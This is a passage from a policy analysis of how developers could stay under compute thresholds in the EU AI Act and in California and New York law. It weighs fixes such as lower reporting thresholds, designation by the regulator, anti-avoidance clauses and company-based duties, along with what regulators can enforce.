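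Developers could try to avoid the lower threshold too, but they would have much less reason to. A company that planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut its training compute by more than 90% to avoid filing a short form. The expensive duties would still begin at 10^25 FLOP.

The main drawback of a lower threshold is that more organisations would have to file. Pistillo and Villalobos's counts suggest that a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have added about 20 organisations at the end of 2024. That number has probably grown a lot since, because 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.1 million at $2 per H100-hour. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be a reasonable compromise.

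California's legislators instead excluded foundation models below the compute threshold from their bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this exclusion among the changes made to answer opponents' concerns.

### Designation by the regulator

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model whatever its compute. The Commission may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Annex XIII, it must consider compute alongside the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered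 business users in the EU have access to it.

Criteria based on capability and number of users cover most of the techniques that lower a compute count. A student model can score as well as its teacher, and a small model with good tools can do more than its training compute suggests. A developer can avoid designation only by releasing a weaker model or reaching fewer users, which is roughly what lawmakers wanted.

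However, designation is slow, and the risk duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. If a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in January and the Commission designates it in June, the public will have used it for five months without the assessment that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have needed from the start of its training. The Commission must also know enough about the model to justify a decision, which is difficult when only the company's staff use it.

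Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier from the moment its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, even if the Commission has not designated it. But under the guidelines, a provider must notify only when its model passes 10^25 FLOP or when it makes a large enough modification to a model that already has such capabilities. This will remain the case until the Commission adopts benchmarks or new thresholds in a delegated act. A provider whose 9 × 10^24 FLOP model equals the best in the world may therefore already have the risk duties without having to notify. Fining it would be hard because no official benchmark defines the level its model reached.

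Monitoring more models would also take more staff time. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people in the office work on AI safety. If they had to monitor the models that Epoch AI counted above 10^23 FLOP, of which there are at least 201, each person would have about five, on top of supervising the providers that have notified. Designations add work too, because each needs a reasoned decision and the provider can ask for a new assessment every six months.

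### A clause against artificial arrangements

Neither the AI Act nor the two state laws have a general clause against avoidance like the one in American merger rules. Such a clause could require the authority to count a model's compute as if the developer had not made any arrangement whose essential aim is to keep the count below the threshold.

Such a clause would work well against arrangements whose only purpose is to avoid the threshold. If a developer posts its synthetic data on a website that nobody will find, the authority would add back the 2 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate the data and reach a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If a Californian group gives pre-training to one subsidiary and reinforcement learning to another, the two would count as one developer. A company that modified an open model in eight rounds, keeping each just under a third of the compute used up to that point, would have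 to add the compute from all eight rounds together.

Like the EU principle against abuse, it would not affect a developer that really stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also be weak against exclusions that regulators wrote on purpose. A developer that distils its flagship instead of training a second large model can argue that the Commission chose to leave out the teacher's compute.

The anti-avoidance clause would make ordinary engineering riskier near the threshold. A team that finds a way to save 20% of its compute would need to show that it had reasons other than avoiding the threshold. The evidence would be in emails and planning documents, so the clause would most affect companies that write their reasons down, and others would soon learn not to discuss the threshold in writing. Lawmakers could limit the damage by asking for an explanation only when a model's compute total is less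 than, say, 30% below the threshold. Regulators could also give opinions in advance. The AI Office already encourages providers to consult it informally during training.

In Europe, the clause would have to be in the Act itself, since guidelines that bind nobody cannot support a penalty.

### Duties on the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead of deciding model by model who has to comply. The rules could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development each year.

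If duties applied to the company rather than to each model, most of the counting disputes would no longer matter, including whether two sibling models count as one, whether a teacher model's compute counts toward the student's total, and whether an upgrade counts as a new model. Models used only by staff would also be covered, because the company's duties would not depend on a release.

A threshold based on a company's annual AI spending would have different gaps. Suppose it were $1 billion. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $112 million at $2 per H100-hour, so a company that spent $900 million a year entirely on computing could train eight such models without being covered by the law. A carmaker that spent $1.2 billion on self-driving software would be covered even if it never trained a general-purpose model.

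Companies could also use accounting to stay under a spending threshold. A company that buys chips for $1.2 billion and writes them off over four years might report $300 million a year, while a competitor that rents the same computing would report the whole rent. Companies could also split their research among joint ventures that no single company controls, as they could under California's revenue test. Accountants and tax authorities have long dealt with such questions, so a legislature could borrow the definitions it would need.

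California and New York already combine the two approaches for their heavier duties by testing both compute and revenue. A company can escape those duties by staying below either threshold. A retailer with $30 billion in revenue can avoid the compute test by keeping its model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and a start-up that spends $600 million on one model can avoid the revenue test if it earns $20 million. If meeting either test were enough, the law would cover both companies. But it would also cover every business with $500 million in revenue, so the company test would have to measure AI spending instead.

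### Capability tests and the dropped California draft

California's legislature considered a trigger based on performance. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the version of SB 1047 dated 16 May 2024 also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The comparison would use common benchmarks for leading models. The final bill replaced this with fixed amounts of compute and money.

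The draft would have covered better training methods, distillation and model expansion together, because a developer could not have escaped it by reaching the same performance with fewer operations. But no known model had passed 10^26 operations even by the end of 2024, so developers would have had to compare theirs with an extrapolation. They would also have chosen the benchmarks themselves and judged what performance they could reasonably expect.

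The draft also tied its standard to a single year, 2024. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is the low end of the published estimates, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.4 × 10^23 in 2030. Training with 1.4 × 10^23 operations costs about $150,000 at $2 per H100-hour. A university group could have had the duties of a frontier developer for a model that was by then far from the frontier.

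The AI Act's standard, by contrast, becomes looser as AI advances, because the European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. A model that would have been in the upper tier in 2025 could be outside it in 2028, even though it is just as dangerous.

A capability trigger has two practical weaknesses under either design. The notice comes late because nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer can keep a model's test score below the threshold. If the law applied from a score of 70%, a developer could give the model less time per question, remove its tools, or stop working on that skill until after the test. A regulator that ran its own tests could counter some of this, but the methods are new. The European Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, and its *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on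 embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

Capability tests are better suited to confirming a suspicion about a model than to deciding which models must be declared. The Commission uses them this way when it designates a model or considers a provider's objection.

### What the European Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025. A year later it gained the power to demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

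In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is more than the roughly $11 million that 10^25 FLOP costs at $2 per H100-hour. In California, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is less than 1% of the cost of training a frontier model there.

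A developer that fails to notify faces a fine and a designation with backdated duties. These penalties deter false counts, but they do not affect a developer whose count is correct under a generous definition, because that developer has broken no rule.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the office's other powers. It is also the most useful one in a dispute over compute. Evaluations help less. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and everything else the provider's own staff can reach. But the formula for training compute needs both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and an evaluator can count the parameters from the weights but not the tokens. The Commission depends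 on the developer's records for the token count. It has five years to impose a fine, so developers should have to keep training logs for at least that long.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests.

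Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data summaries, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

None of these accounts describes a request about a compute threshold, and none reports a fine or a designation. The closest they come is Mätzler's remark that the office now expects providers to have checked whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that nobody has raised the question, because the Commission has not named the recipients or published the requests.

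Any dispute over a count might also never become public. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with providers as the preferred first step, with formal powers to be used when talks are not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the security requests did not go to every provider because officials had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

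*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind a letter urging the Commission to use its powers early. Touzet thinks regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible for safety, but those companies have mostly notified already or could not realistically stay under the 10^25 threshold. A developer that deliberately stays just below the threshold would not be an obvious target.

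Insiders may be the best source in such cases, because the evidence of purpose is inside the company. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with model providers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

California's protection is narrower. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who adds up chip-hours may not qualify, and if the company has avoided frontier developer status, none of its staff do. The state's general whistleblower law would still protect someone who reasonably believed that the company had broken the law, but an employee who reports lawful avoidance has no violation to cite.

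### Pairing a fixed line with a broad standard

A common argument is that combining a fixed threshold with a broad standard gives a law most of the benefits of each. A fixed threshold is easy to apply and lets developers plan. A broad standard, such as capabilities that match the most advanced models, is harder to avoid, but developers cannot be sure in advance how an authority will apply it. A law with both can sort most models by the threshold and use the standard only for the few that get around it.

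A compute threshold is cheap to apply and predictable for models far from it, but close to it the compute count is uncertain. With a 30% margin of error, two honest estimates of the same model could fall on different sides of 10^25 if the true total is between about 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. If a regulator looked at models between 10^24 and 10^27, with equal numbers in each tenfold range, only about 9% would be in this uncertain band. These would include most of the models whose developers have a reason to dispute the count.

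How hard a standard is to avoid depends on who applies it. Under the SB 1047 draft, developers would have applied it to themselves, and a company inclined to count its compute in its own favor would probably interpret its benchmark results the same way. Under the AI Act, officials apply it, which removes that problem, but they have to find the model first. The table tests earlier examples against the current EU threshold and three additions to it.

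| Example | Threshold as now | Report at 10^24 | Designation | Clause against artificial arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan cut from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 because of the law | Not covered | Reported | If capable enough | No effect |
| 9 × 10^24 of training, with 2 × 10^24 of data posted where nobody will look | Not covered on a literal reading | Reported | If capable enough | Covered |
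| Student of 7 × 10^24 with a teacher of 3 × 10^25 | Not covered | Reported | If capable enough | Rarely any effect |
| Open model of 9 × 10^24, plus 2.9 × 10^24 from an unrelated company | No clear duty | Reported by both | If capable enough | No effect |
| Model of 4 × 10^25 that only staff use | Disputed | Reported, if the duty starts with training | Disputed | No effect |

The Commission could designate the models in the first four examples, but only if someone brings them to its attention, which the report at 10^24 would do.

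The uncertainty of a standard burdens developers less than the argument implies, at least in Europe. Designation for capability is not retroactive, so a developer below the threshold does not face a fine for wrongly guessing that its model would not be designated. The drawback is that the developer benefits from staying below the threshold until the Commission designates its model. Backdating the duties would remove that benefit, but every developer with a capable model would then have to act as if the Commission had already designated it, and the threshold would no longer show which developers have the duties.

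The hardest claim to check is that combining a fixed threshold with a power to designate models below it keeps most of the benefits of each. The EU has had both since August 2025, but no designation has been reported, so there is no record of how they work together. American merger law has for decades combined a fixed threshold with a rule against devices for avoiding it, and researchers still find more deals just under the threshold than expected. If the Commission never designates a model, developers will learn to treat 10^25 operations as the whole rule, but if it designates often, they will no longer be able to use the threshold to predict which models are covered.

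A threshold and a standard work best together when regulators rarely designate models but developers expect to be designated if they deserve it. That requires regular information about models just below the threshold, which neither a threshold nor a standard supplies. A reporting duty at a few times 10^24 FLOP would probably do more for the EU system than an anti-avoidance clause, because it would cover the developer that cut its plan, the student model and the modified open model without anyone having to prove a motive. California and New York have only a threshold, so they would gain more from some power to designate models. With only a reporting duty added, the state would learn about a model but could do nothing about it.

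### Who can change the thresholds

Any fixed threshold becomes outdated, so its usefulness depends partly on who can change it. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 figure by delegated act, and can add benchmarks and other indicators, to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council then have three months to object, extendable by another three. The Commission had not adopted such an act when it issued its guidelines in July 2025, and Mayer Brown's list of AI Act developments from summer 2026 does not include one.

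Raising the threshold could also reduce the Commission's reach. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommended, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would leave the upper tier unless the Commission designated it. Developers planning models near 10^26 FLOP would then gain the most from counting compute carefully.

California's legislature decides which models its law covers, and the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations. SB 1047 would instead have let a new state board update that coverage by regulation. New York's threshold is also set in statute, so changing it takes a new law. The office that will advise New York's legislature does not have to report until January 2028.

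Leaving the threshold to legislators protects developers from sudden changes by officials, but it also makes the threshold slow to change. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and an ordinary California bill passed that year would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did.
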